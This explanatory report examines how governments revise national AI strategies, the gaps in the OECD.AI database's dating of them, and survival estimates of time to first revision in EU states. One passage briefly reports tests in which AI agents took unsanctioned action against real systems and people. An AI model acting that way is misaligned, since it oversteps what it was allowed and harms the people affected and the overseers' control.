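# How national AI strategies are revised as AI capabilities change

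## What a national AI strategy is and what counts as revising one

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out goals and actions on artificial intelligence (AI) for a whole country. A document counts whatever its title, and governments have called theirs strategies, action plans, roadmaps, policy frameworks and strategic programmes. Canada published what scholars widely regard as the first in 2017, and China and Finland followed within the year. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) searched for a strategy in 205 states and found that 95 had one by the end of 2025.

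National AI strategies spread quickly at first. Japan, France and Germany adopted theirs in 2018, according to *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), a note for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries that also keeps a database of AI policies. *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020) reported that in January 2020 the world's 15 largest economies all either had a strategy or were working on one. Faveri and Bhasin counted 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020 and 68 by the end of 2022, and found another 30 strategies in preparation at the end of 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so roughly seven in ten of the countries with a strategy wrote their first one before such chatbots reached the general public.

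The definition excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI, and plans for one sector or one part of the state, such as Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service. Faveri and Bhasin also exclude both. These exclusions affect the count of a country's revisions. Galindo and colleagues list the United Kingdom among the countries that had a strategy in 2018, when the government signed a "sector deal" on AI with industry. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) dates the British strategy to September 2021. The 2021 document is a revision if the 2018 deal counts as a strategy; otherwise it is Britain's first.

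### What governments put in them, and who does the writing

Most national AI strategies aim to build up AI research and capacity. Faveri and Bhasin read 74 strategy texts and found that 71 supported national AI research, 68 committed to ethical use of AI, and 61 aimed to build national capacity. Human rights was a goal in 23 and national security in only 15. Fewer than 30 emphasised legislation and regulation. According to Galindo and colleagues, the usual tools are funding for research institutes, access to public data, computing capacity, training, and a short list of favoured sectors, which nearly always includes transport and health care.

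National AI strategies vary widely in how precise their commitments are. Ireland's 2024 update lists the department responsible for each action. Poland's draft policy of April 2026 sets numerical targets for 2030, such as increasing the computing power that the national academic network offers for AI from 3 to 40 exaflops, according to the official impact assessment, the Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026). Canada's strategy of June 2026 has six pillars and more than C$2 billion of spending, some of it already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). But the Canadian Press found it "light on timelines and details" in a report that Darpan published as *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026).

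A ministry usually drafts a national AI strategy. Galindo and colleagues found that this is most often the ministry for information technology, for the economy or finance, or for education and science. Some governments coordinate the work more centrally, as France does from the prime minister's office, and others set up a new unit, such as Singapore's National AI Office. Outside experts sit on advisory councils, and officials commonly consult the public before they finish the text. More than 11,000 Canadians took part in the consultation before Canada's 2026 strategy.

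Consultation also slows the process. The Polish ministry sent its draft to an expert group in May 2025 and to the public that June, received about 1,000 proposed changes from nearly 200 people and organisations, and was still circulating a draft resolution in April 2026. Those eleven months covered only part of the drafting, and AI can change a lot in that time.

### Why a strategy binds almost nobody, and a law does

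Companies break no rule by ignoring a national AI strategy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* classes the British document as "a strategy rather than legislation" that directs public programmes and creates no duties of conduct for AI systems. The strategy is the government's promise about its own behaviour, and a government that breaks that promise faces political consequences.

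Some strategies do have legal force inside the state. Poland adopts its policy by cabinet resolution, under a 2006 act on development policy, and the impact assessment lists the cabinet and a dozen other bodies that must carry it out. It lists benefits but no obligations for the country's five million or so businesses. In Portugal, the cabinet resolution that approved the AI agenda for 2026–2030 also set budget conditions for it and gave it priority for European funds, according to Mondaq's *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda 2026-2030*.

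A national AI strategy and AI legislation can proceed separately, as they did in Canada. The country's first attempt at a general AI statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* (2026). The government still published a new strategy seventeen months later. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places that regulate advanced AI without hosting a company that builds the most capable models. Only 22 percent of the provisions it mapped are in binding law. Definitions of general-purpose AI appeared mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where, in the paper's words, "precision carries the least consequence".

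Strategies still influence funding and attention. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reviews research on how they steer institutions towards some priorities and make some risks more visible than others. This influence is hard to measure, so the effects of revising a strategy are hard to measure too.

Strategies and regulations become outdated in different ways because they differ in legal force. A strategy steers money and priorities, so it becomes outdated when ministers keep funding the problems that were prominent when they signed it and neglect newer ones. A regulation fixes definitions and duties, so it becomes outdated when its definitions no longer cover the right cases. For example, the Californian statute SB 53, described by Schwab and colleagues, treats a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, and places duties on the developers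 of such models. If engineers learn to get the same abilities with a tenth of the computing, an equally dangerous model can fall below the threshold, and its developer would not have those duties. Courts and officials must keep applying the threshold as written until the legislature, or an agency with delegated powers, changes it.

An outdated strategy does less harm than an outdated law, because officials can stop consulting it. It is also easier to revise. The Portuguese resolution, for example, lets one minister update the action plan in coordination with the finance minister. But a revised strategy is weaker evidence of change than an amended law, because a government can quickly announce an update without changing what it does.

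### The ways a strategy changes or ends

A revision is any official change to a strategy, and there are three kinds: replacement, refresh and supplement.

A government replaces its strategy when it issues a new one in its place. Singapore launched its first strategy in 2019 and its second, NAIS 2.0, in December 2023, according to BritCham Singapore's *Work on sector-wide AI projects has begun, starting with aviation sector*.

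A refresh is an official update that keeps the old strategy in force and changes or adds actions. In May 2026, for example, Singapore kept the vision and the ten "enablers" of NAIS 2.0, renamed one of them, and set a new priority under each (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy*, 2026). In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, the minister called the update a "double-click" rather than a system reboot.

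A supplement is a separate document that extends part of a strategy without changing the original text. The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of 2025 supplemented the infrastructure, adoption and skills sections of the 2021 strategy.

A strategy can also end or fade without being revised. One way is absorption, in which a government folds its AI strategy into a wider digital one. Ireland published an AI strategy in 2021 and a refresh in November 2024, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Digital and AI Strategy*. In February 2026 it published a joint digital and AI strategy with 90 deliverables, ranging from cyber security to online safety for children, as the Department of the Taoiseach (the Irish prime minister) announced in *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026). The full text, *Digital Ireland*, presents the plan as building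 on both the AI strategy and the earlier digital framework. On a strict reading, Ireland no longer has a strategy devoted to AI, yet its AI policy is newer and more detailed than it was. The definitions here count absorption as an ending, which makes some active governments look idle.

Neglect is the opposite case, in which a strategy stays formally in force but nobody updates it. Poland's cabinet adopted its AI policy on 28 December 2020. The policy was still in force in April 2026, although the responsible ministry conceded in its impact assessment that the technology, the regulation and the strategic outlook had all changed significantly. This is a mild case, since a successor was being prepared, but the ministry showed no draft to anyone outside until more than four years after the policy was adopted.

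The last kind of revision is revocation, in which a new government cancels its predecessor's policy outright. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Three days later he ordered his staff to write a new action plan. Biden's order gave instructions to federal agencies and was not labeled a strategy, but it meets the definition because it covered the whole country and set goals and actions.

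Real documents do not always fit these categories, and the labels people give them are unreliable. Global Government Forum called Canada's June 2026 strategy "new", Baker McKenzie called it "refreshed" and The Canadian Press called it "updated". Hungary's strategy is even harder to classify. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes the 2020 version as setting out a vision for the decade to 2030. In September 2025 the government published a "renewed" strategy for 2025–2030, which keeps the main objectives of 2020 and adds new measures, according to the ministry's statement in Trade Magazin's *Hungary's Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2025-2030) published*. A more useful test is whether anyone still follows the old strategy after the new one is published. By that test, Hungary's 2025 strategy is probably a replacement that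 keeps much of the earlier content. Governments could remove the doubt by stating whether the old strategy still applies. The Polish Council of Ministers does so in the draft *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku* (2026), where one line would establish the new policy and the next would end the legal force of the 2020 resolution.

### Three devices for keeping a policy up to date

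Lawmakers and officials who expect a policy to age can write the remedy into it beforehand. Three devices are common enough to examine.

A scheduled review is a duty, written in advance, to re-examine a policy by a date or at a fixed interval. For example, a clause might read, *The minister shall review this strategy every two years and publish the findings.* In Hungary, the ministry promised to review the renewed strategy annually, and the law firm CMS describes the duty as one of yearly "review and adjustment". An official who reads the strategy each year and changes nothing has met a duty to review, but not a duty to adjust.

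A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a set date unless someone renews it. If the government does nothing, the policy ends, whereas a policy with only a scheduled review stays in force. A year in a title, as in "strategy to 2030", is weaker than either, because usually nothing lapses when the year arrives.

A capability trigger requires action or review once AI systems reach a stated ability, or some measurable stand-in for it. One might read: *When any developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the minister shall review this strategy within six months.* A trigger that counts training operations, like this one, is called a compute threshold. Unlike the other two kinds of trigger, which follow the calendar, capability triggers follow the technology. Their weakness is that someone has to choose the right ability or stand-in years ahead, and someone has to notice when a model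 reaches it.

### What "current" means

A strategy is current if its text accounts for what frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can do now, which even a recently published strategy may fail to do.

The Irish case shows why the standard for an up-to-date strategy has to change as AI advances. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's 2024 refresh, *Ireland's National AI Strategy*, described the chat interface of November 2022 as a step change in general-purpose AI. Officials also commissioned a study of how generative AI, which produces text, images and software, might affect the Irish economy. This brought the strategy up to date with chatbots, but by the summer of 2026 the frontier had moved to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. That July the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two leading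 developers published accounts of agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A strategy that dealt well with chatbots but did not cover agents would have been current in 2024 and out of date two years later.

To take account of a new capability, a strategy also has to change policy in response, not just name the capability. Ministers can mention "generative AI" or "agents" in a foreword without changing any spending. Singapore's refreshed strategy is a modest example of a policy change. Because AI has become more capable and easier to use, the government added a new aim to its talent policy, which is to develop people who know a profession and can also apply AI within it. Many strategies will meet this test in some chapters but not others.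 For example, a strategy might be up to date on skills but years behind on security.

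## What the OECD.AI database records and what it leaves out

Anyone who wants to know how often governments revise their national AI strategies needs a dated list of each strategy's versions. The usual starting point is the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, the OECD's public database of national AI policies. Susan Ariel Aaronson (2023), in *Building Trust in AI*, a study for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (a Canadian think tank), called the OECD's site the world's best source on public policies for AI, but she also found blank entries, dead links and outdated information on it.

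The Navigator is still useful for learning that a strategy exists, but it is a poor source for when the strategy changed, because the exact dates on its entries show when the database was edited.

### How an entry gets into the database

The OECD began collecting policies in 2019 through an online survey. Each government can appoint one or more national contact points to complete it. Under the OECD's February 2023 guidance, they answer three broad questions: which bodies coordinate the country's AI policy, what the government is doing to carry out the OECD's recommendations on AI, and how it is responding to ethical problems such as safety and accountability. They label each policy with at least one of 25 instruments. Contact points are to use the label "National strategies, agendas and plans" even for a strategy that the country is only planning to launch, so an entry with that label does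 not prove that a strategy exists.

Further questions cover the budget, private funding and whether anyone has evaluated the policy. The guidance includes no question about when the policy changed or what it replaced. The OECD encourages contact points to overwrite outdated answers, which keeps the catalogue tidy but means readers can no longer see the earlier wording.

The Navigator replaced the original database in 2025. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, which documents a tool built on the Navigator, new submissions now appear on the site immediately. OECD analysts and the contact points review them afterwards, and the contact points validate their country's data twice a year. Nobody vets the policies for effectiveness. Submission is voluntary, and national officials rather than OECD staff decide what to list, as *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI*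 (Aaronson, 2022) had already pointed out.

An entry can have these fields, though few entries fill in all of them:

| Field | What it holds | Use for a history of revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Added on, added by | The day the entry reached the Navigator and who put it there | None |
| Updated on, updated by | The day of the last edit and who made it | None |
| Start year, end year | Years only | A first approximation |
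| Status | For example "Active" or "Inactive – initiative complete" | Shows that a policy ended, but not what followed |
| Initiative type | For example "National AI strategy" | Separates strategies from other policies |
| Responsible organisation | Usually a ministry | Shows where to look for the original |
| Evaluated, results public | Yes or no | Weak, for reasons given below |
| Description | Free text | Often the only place that mentions an earlier or later version |

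The OECD's entry for Cyprus, *National AI Strategy* (2025), has a start year of 2019, an end year of 2020 and the status "Inactive – initiative complete". The description adds that "a revised/updated strategy was prepared in 2020 with an action plan", but the entry has no link to that strategy. A reader who saw only the years and status would conclude that Cyprus had a strategy for a year and then stopped.

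### How many entries there are, and what they are

In 2026 the OECD counted 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents from more than 80 jurisdictions. Most of them are not strategies. Canada's was the only national AI strategy among the twenty initiatives on the first page of the OECD's list in the second half of 2026. More than half were software tools or platforms, including a Turkish system for scoring exam answers and a British one that summarises meetings. The rest included a municipal ordinance from Argentina and guidelines for civil servants.

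The number of initiatives in the database grew quickly, from about 800 in February 2023 to more than 1,000 at the end of 2024 and more than 1,300 when the OECD launched the Navigator. The number of countries grew much more slowly. The OECD counted 69 in February 2023, and *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), a web page of the old database, still listed 69 in March 2025. Faveri and Bhasin count 27 more countries with a strategy at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022, so the old database missed much of the period in which governments were responding to ChatGPT.

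The Philippines is one of the countries missing from the OECD's list as it stood in December 2024. Its government had two AI strategies by then, a roadmap from 2021 and a second roadmap launched in July 2024.

The OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit*, an FAQ page, says that the collection's coverage of lower-income and non-OECD countries is limited and that the OECD is working to improve it.

### Dates of edits and dates of policies

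Four entries show what goes wrong when someone treats the Navigator's dates as policy dates.

| Strategy | Date of the policy | Added on | Updated on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, National AI Strategy 2.0 | 4 December 2023 | 9 July 2025 | 25 December 2025 |
| Philippines, National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 | July 2024 | 24 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 |
| Canada, Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | 2017 | 9 July 2025 | 25 November 2026 |
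| Cyprus, National AI Strategy | 2019 | 9 July 2025 | 25 December 2025 |

The OECD's entry for Singapore, *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), has an "added on" date nineteen months after the government released the strategy. Neither that date nor the date of the entry's last edit marks a policy change. Singapore next revised its strategy on 20 May 2026.

The July date is probably not when the OECD first listed the strategy. Canada's 2017 strategy has the same "added on" date, although Aaronson had already reviewed its entry on the old site in 2022. The OECD's entry on its own platform, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), also has that date. Most likely, the staff moved the old records to the new system on one day. All of these entries list a "National contact point" as the contributor, even the one about the OECD's platform, so that label is probably a default. Three of them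 were also last edited on Christmas Day 2025, which looks like another bulk operation.

For the Philippines, by contrast, "added on" probably does mean the first listing, since the country was missing from the old database. The OECD's *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0* (2026) entered the Navigator 21 months after the roadmap's launch, and an analyst edited it four days later. The OECD had set aside a period before the release of its toolkit to find and upload missing policies, which may be how the roadmap got in. The "added on" field therefore records a data transfer for the older entries and a first listing for some of the newer ones, and the page does not show which.

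Editing can also make an old policy look newer than it is. An analyst last edited the OECD's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2025) five months after Canada launched the strategy's successor. The summary now describes a strategy concerned in part with the standardisation of "(generative) AI", but the overview beneath it describes the C$125 million that the 2017 budget set aside for research and talent, years before generative AI became a policy concern. Anyone who searched the entries for "generative AI" to find strategies that had been revised to address it would pick out one from 2017.

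The Singapore entry lists the responsible body as the Ministry of Communications and Information, which has since been renamed the Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

### What Aaronson found on evaluations and end dates

Aaronson's study is the closest published look at the quality of the entries. She and a research assistant, Emily Tyler, compared everything that 62 governments (61 countries and the European Union) had listed by 25 August 2022 with what those governments had published at home. Of the 814 initiatives listed, 30 were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780.

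Governments had marked 48 of the 780 as evaluated. Aaronson looked for the evaluations, and this is what she found:

- 27 had no link to any evaluation;
- eight linked to reports that described a policy without assessing whether it had worked;
- three linked to evaluations that were still in progress or gave no method;
- three linked to error pages, and two to government websites without the evaluation;
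- one linked to a Japanese document that she could not translate;
- four had a finished evaluation with a clear method, one of which she had to request by email from Norway.

Only one of the four assessments concerned a national AI strategy. The consultancy Accenture assessed Canada's 2017 strategy in 2020 with CIFAR, the institute in charge of the strategy, and Aaronson was unsure how independent the assessment was. The other three covered a Canadian genomics organisation, a Danish innovation fund and the Norwegian data protection authority. She classed 174 entries as strategies, the largest group, and governments had marked 13 of those as evaluated.

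OECD staff told Aaronson that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and that it might be too early to evaluate them. She answered that some of the listed programmes were decades old. The staff's argument was stronger for strategies, because a plan from 2020 was only two years old when she looked. Her count also includes only what governments had reported, so it may miss some that assessed their strategies but never told the OECD. The "evaluated" field is not reliable enough to show which governments had evidence when they revised their strategies. In the Canadian entry, the answer to "Are evaluation results public?" is still "No", although Aaronson cites the published report.

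Her findings on start and end dates matter more for counting revisions. Poland's strategy appeared twice under the same title, once with a publication date of January 2021 and no end date, and once with dates of 2020 to 2030. Both entries describe the one policy that the Polish cabinet adopted in December 2020. A script that treated each entry as a version would count a revision within weeks of the original. Aaronson's four duplicates do not include this pair, so her cleaned total still includes the Polish policy twice.

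Start dates can also mislead. Italy's entry for a supercomputing centre has a start date of 1969, the year the research consortium behind it was founded, but the centre itself is probably younger.

The new platform's data still needs this kind of checking. Oxera (2026), an economics consultancy that publishes a map of European AI policies, downloaded the Navigator's data on 21 May 2026. It then checked whether each policy was still current, corrected titles and links, added four policies that the Navigator lacked, and dropped six that had expired in 2025. Oxera's map covers laws and guidance, so this is indirect evidence about strategies, but the same contact points maintain the Navigator's entries for both.

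### Where the sources disagree

Other lists of strategies also contain errors. Faveri and Bhasin consulted the OECD's database and concluded that it and similar collections were either outdated or used a different definition. They then built their own list, which is the best available count of countries with a strategy. The appendix classes New Zealand's and Viet Nam's strategies as still in progress.

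The OECD's old database includes Viet Nam and New Zealand, but being listed there doesn't show that a country has a national AI strategy, because governments also list research programmes, ethics guidelines and plans. New Zealand, for example, had reported a trade agreement with provisions on AI. According to the governments' own documents, Viet Nam's prime minister approved a national AI strategy to 2030 in January 2021, by Decision 127, and New Zealand's government published its strategy in July 2025.

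The text of Faveri and Bhasin's paper counts 95 countries with a strategy and 30 with one in progress, but the appendix lists 93 and 32. Moving New Zealand and Viet Nam from the second group to the first would make the numbers agree, so Faveri and Bhasin may have known that both countries already had strategies. They do not explain the difference, so this is a guess, but it would mean that the total of 95 is right and the appendix is wrong. The appendix matters more than the total for studying revision. Leaving Viet Nam off its list of countries with strategies removes one whose strategy was nearly five years old at the end of 2025, which is useful evidence of how long strategies go unrevised.

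### How to build a usable revision history

No public source lists every version of each country's AI strategy in order, but a researcher can assemble that list from several of them. The method below uses the Navigator as an index and takes the facts from other sources.

1. List every document. Filter the Navigator for the type "National AI strategy", add the countries in Faveri and Bhasin's appendix, including those that they mark as in progress, and search government websites for the rest. Give each version and each supplement its own row. Keep the rejected documents on a separate sheet with the reason for rejecting them, since a digital strategy with a chapter on AI may turn out to be what replaced an AI strategy.

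2. Take the date from the original document or the official announcement. Adoption and publication can fall on different days, as in Poland, so record both and use the same one for every country. Record the day where possible. Faveri and Bhasin recorded the year, which is enough to count revisions but too coarse to compare them with the release of AI systems. A strategy dated 2022 could have appeared ten months before ChatGPT or two weeks after it.

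3. Link each document to the one before it. The Navigator does not do this. On the OECD's page for Canada, the strategies of 2017 and 2026 are separate entries with nothing to connect them. Faveri and Bhasin also cite a Canadian update from 2022, which the overview of the 2017 entry does not mention. The chain therefore has at least three links, and a researcher who worked from the two entries alone would put Canada's first revision four years too late.

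4. Code the type of revision (replacement, refresh or supplement) from the text, and ignore the title. Singapore's entry in the Navigator describes the strategy of 2023 as "refreshed" and, in the next sentence, as the second strategy, although it was a replacement and the refresh came only in May 2026. Two people should code the documents separately and compare results, because cases like Hungary's renewed strategy of 2025 can reasonably go either way.

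5. Check the dates against archived copies of web pages, such as those in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Governments sometimes replace a document at the same address without announcing it, and two archived copies will show between which dates that happened. An archived copy proves that a document was online by a given day, and the document may have been there for months already. The same goes for the Navigator itself. The OECD (2025) asks users to cite it with the date on which they consulted it, and a researcher should save a copy of each entry on that date too.

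6. Look for missed revisions in Digital Policy Alert, a public tracker that records government decisions on digital matters as dated events. Digital Policy Alert puts Singapore's strategy of 4 December 2023 and the update of 20 May 2026 on one timeline, which is what the Navigator lacks. It has gaps as well. Both events have the label "adoption", so the type of revision still needs coding by hand. The 2019 strategy appears only in a description, and the timeline alone would therefore not give the interval between Singapore's first strategy and its first revision.

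7. For a country with no known revision, record the date of the last search. That country is a censored case: its first strategy has lasted at least until that day, and nobody knows how much longer it will last. An empty result in the Navigator is not enough to put a country in this group, as the Philippine example shows.

Steps 2 and 3 take the most time because somebody has to find and read documents in dozens of languages. Faveri and Bhasin left out eleven strategies because they were not in English. Machine translation now makes that harder to justify, but a coder should still check the passage that states whether an older strategy remains in force.

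The OECD could save researchers much of this work by adding two fields to each entry, for the date the government adopted the document and the entry it replaces. Contact points should know both. Governments would benefit too, since the OECD now draws on the Navigator for a tool meant to help ministries with their own policies. Its documentation gives the example of a ministry that looks up what other countries in its region have done while updating its national AI strategy. If the entries for those countries are out of date, the ministry may copy policies that they have since dropped.

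## How often strategies are revised

The best official dates for revisions of national AI strategies cover only the European Union. They come from *Set enabling conditions for AI development and uptake in the European Union*, a chapter of an OECD report on the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, under which member states agreed to align their AI policies and investments. The OECD released the report on 10 November 2025, but the dates stop at the end of 2024 because it surveyed and interviewed the governments that year.

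By then 24 of the 27 member states had a strategy. Croatia, Greece and Slovakia were still preparing theirs. Ten of the 24 had revised their strategy at least once.

| Country | First strategy | First revision by end of 2024 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2017 | 2020 | 3 |
| France | 2018 | 2022 | 4 |
| Germany | 2018 | 2020 | 2 |
| Sweden | 2018 | none | 6+ |
| Czechia | 2019 | 2024 | 5 |
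| Denmark | 2019 | 2024 | 5 |
| Estonia | 2019 | 2021 | 2 |
| Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Portugal | 2019 | none | 5+ |
| Italy, Spain | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |
| Bulgaria, Cyprus, Hungary, Latvia | 2020 | none | 4+ |
| Austria, Ireland | 2021 | 2024 | 3 |
| Poland, Slovenia | 2021 | none | 3+ |
| Belgium | 2022 | none | 2+ |
| Romania | 2024 | none | 0+ |

Governments first revised ten of the strategies after an average of 3.5 years. This average underestimates how long strategies last because it leaves out the 14 that governments had not revised by the end of 2024, which were already 3.9 years old on average. Counting those 14 as revised on the last day of 2024 would still give an underestimate, because it would assign each one the shortest interval it could have.

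### Counting strategies that are still unrevised

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as the study observed them. Applied to strategies, it takes one age at a time. It asks what share of the strategies that reached that age unrevised, and that were still under observation, got through it without a revision. It then multiplies the shares together:

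S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t)

Here n is the number of strategies still unrevised and under observation at a given age, d is the number revised at that age, and S(t) is the estimated share still unrevised after t years.

Romania's strategy was less than a year old at the end of 2024, so it drops out before the first step. At two years, 23 strategies remain, and Estonia and Germany revised theirs, which leaves 21/23, or 91 percent, unrevised. Belgium's strategy then drops out because the data end before its third year. At three years, 20 strategies remain, and Austria, Finland and Ireland revised theirs, which leaves 17/20 unrevised. The estimated share of strategies still unrevised after three years is 0.913 × 0.85 = 0.776. The later steps work the same way.

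| Years since first strategy | Under observation | Revised at this age | Share still unrevised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 47% |

The median time to first revision is five years, a year and a half longer than the simple average. The estimate does not extend past five years because only one strategy, Sweden's, was older than that.

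The estimated share of strategies still unrevised after five years depends heavily on the assumed order of events within a year. By convention, a strategy that drops out of the data unrevised at five years still counts among those that could have been revised at that age. If the five strategies from 2019 that dropped out at five years were instead assumed to have left before the Czech and Danish revisions, and the same order were applied at earlier ages, the share would fall from 47 to 18 percent. The convention is the better choice here because the unrevised strategies had lasted about half a year longer on average. A strategy from an unknown day in 2019 had lasted between five and six years by 31 December 2024, whereas one from the same year that a government revised at some point in 2024 had lasted between four and six.

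The estimate also rests on only 24 countries. Greenwood's formula, the standard measure of uncertainty for this method, gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points at five years, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 22 to 71 percent. The interval assumes a random sample from a larger group, but these countries are nearly the whole EU, so it is better read as a warning that one or two countries can move the result.

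### Which documents count

The figure of ten revisions follows the OECD's labels in most cases, but Denmark and Finland needed a decision.

Denmark published a national AI strategy in 2019 and a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence in 2024. The OECD lists both without labeling the second an update, but the Strategic Approach is broad enough to count as a revision. It covers ethical AI, the competitiveness of Danish companies and AI in the public sector, and it runs from 2024 to 2027 with its own budget of DKK 133 million.

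Finland published its first AI strategy in 2017, and the OECD records an update in 2020. The update is presumably Artificial Intelligence 4.0, which the chapter names as an early strategy alongside Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence. If Artificial Intelligence 4.0 is counted as a separate programme, Finland never revised its first strategy and folded AI into a digital plan in 2022.

The ten could reasonably also include Lithuania's 2023–2026 action plan for AI technologies, which the OECD dates to 2022, and the Dutch government-wide vision on generative AI, published in January 2024. The OECD lists both in brackets beside the main strategy. They resemble supplements, which count as revisions, although the Dutch one covers only generative AI.

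| What counts as a first revision | Unrevised after five years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The ten revisions above | 47% | 5 years |
| Without Denmark's 2024 document | 54% | not reached |
| Without Finland's 2020 update | 52% | not reached |
| Without either | 59% | not reached |
| The ten, plus Lithuania's plan and the Dutch vision | 33% | 5 years |

"Not reached" means that more than half of the strategies had not been revised at five years, so the time it takes for half to be revised cannot be determined from the data. Under all of these choices, most strategies had not been revised after four years.

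### What 2025 and 2026 add

At least five of the 14 governments have revised their strategies since. Luxembourg launched a new one in May 2025, which the OECD mentions in a footnote but leaves out of its analysis, and Hungary published its renewed strategy that September. Portugal's Council of Ministers approved the National AI Agenda on 8 January 2026. Sweden's government presented a new strategy on 20 February 2026, according to AI Sweden (2026), the country's national centre for applied AI. Cyprus's cabinet approved a strategy for 2026–2032 on 10 November 2026, as the Cyprus News Agency reported in *Το Υπουργικό ενέκρινε τη νέα Εθνική Στρατηγική για την ΤΝ 2026-2032* (2026).

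Hungary took five years to revise its strategy, Luxembourg and Cyprus six, Portugal seven and Sweden eight, counted in whole years. Including these countries raises the average of the known intervals from 3.5 to 4.5 years. The average rose because the first figure left out these slower countries, which had not yet finished their revisions, not because governments slowed down between 2024 and 2026.

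The nine remaining countries are Belgium, Bulgaria, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Slovenia. Poland had only a draft in April 2026. Malta consulted the public on a "realigned" strategy from 20 November 2025 to 16 February 2026 (Ministry for the Economy, Enterprise and Strategic Projects, *Realignment of the National AI Strategy*, 2025), but no adopted text is on record. The OECD's table is the last systematic check of the other seven.

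It is safer to calculate two extremes for these nine countries. In the slowest case, none had revised its strategy by the end of 2026. In the fastest case, all nine revised as early as the evidence allows, which means 2026 for Poland and Malta and 2025 for the other seven. Adding the five new revisions while leaving the nine where they stood at the end of 2024 would make revision look too fast, because only countries known to have revised would still be under observation after that date.

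| Years since first strategy | Unrevised, data to 2024 | To 2026, slowest case | To 2026, fastest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 92% | 88% |
| 3 | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| 4 | 62% | 65% | 54% |
| 5 | 47% | 51% | 29% |
| 6 | no estimate | 40% | 13% |

The median is five years in the fastest case and six in the slowest, where the six-year figure holds by one percentage point. With the ten earlier revisions coded as above, no outcome in the nine countries could move the median outside that range.

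Announced revisions can take a long time to finish. The OECD named eight governments that were updating their strategies: Cyprus, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Slovenia. At least four had finished by December 2026. Cyprus, the last of those four, finished almost two years after the end of 2024, though an update was already under way when the OECD collected its data. Statements such as the OECD's, that most strategies "have been updated or are being reviewed", therefore combine finished work with work that may be years from completion. Of the 12 member states that published a strategy before 2020, six had revised it by the end of 2024.

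### Whether revisions come in waves

First revisions of national AI strategies in the EU clustered in 2024, whereas a steady revision cycle would have spread them out as strategies aged. Germany and Finland made their first revisions in 2020, Estonia in 2021 and France in 2022. No EU government made a first revision in 2023, and six did in 2024.

Older strategies are more likely to be due for revision, and there were more of them in 2024 than before, so age could explain some of the rise in revisions that year. Comparing strategies of the same age removes most of that effect. Between 2021 and 2023, there were 24 cases of an unrevised strategy reaching three or four years old, and the government revised it that year in only one of them (France). In 2024 there were ten such cases, and four governments revised their strategies (Austria, Ireland, Italy and Spain). The year evidently mattered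 as well as the age. About half of the member states told the OECD that generative AI had prompted them to revise.

The pace has stayed high since. The EU had four first revisions in 71 strategy-years up to the end of 2023, or about one in 18, and at least 11 in 45 from 2024 to 2026, or about one in four. Each strategy that was unrevised at the start of a calendar year counts as one strategy-year. These figures fit a lasting rise at least as well as a temporary wave, although three years are too few to tell which it is.

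For the rest of the world, the closest data to a time series comes from Faveri and Bhasin, who grouped the 74 texts they analysed by year of publication.

| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 3 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

Faveri and Bhasin's yearly counts peak in 2019 and 2024, but the counts don't show whether the first peak came from first strategies and the second from revisions. They counted each update as an additional strategy, and their yearly totals do not separate updates from first strategies. Their examples from 2024 include Ireland, Italy and Spain, which all updated their strategies that year, but also Jamaica, Nigeria and Zambia. The sample has 23 texts from 2023 to 2025, and 27 countries gained a strategy in those years, so new countries alone could account for all 23. One of their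 chart legends gives six strategies for 2025, but the total of 74 requires five.

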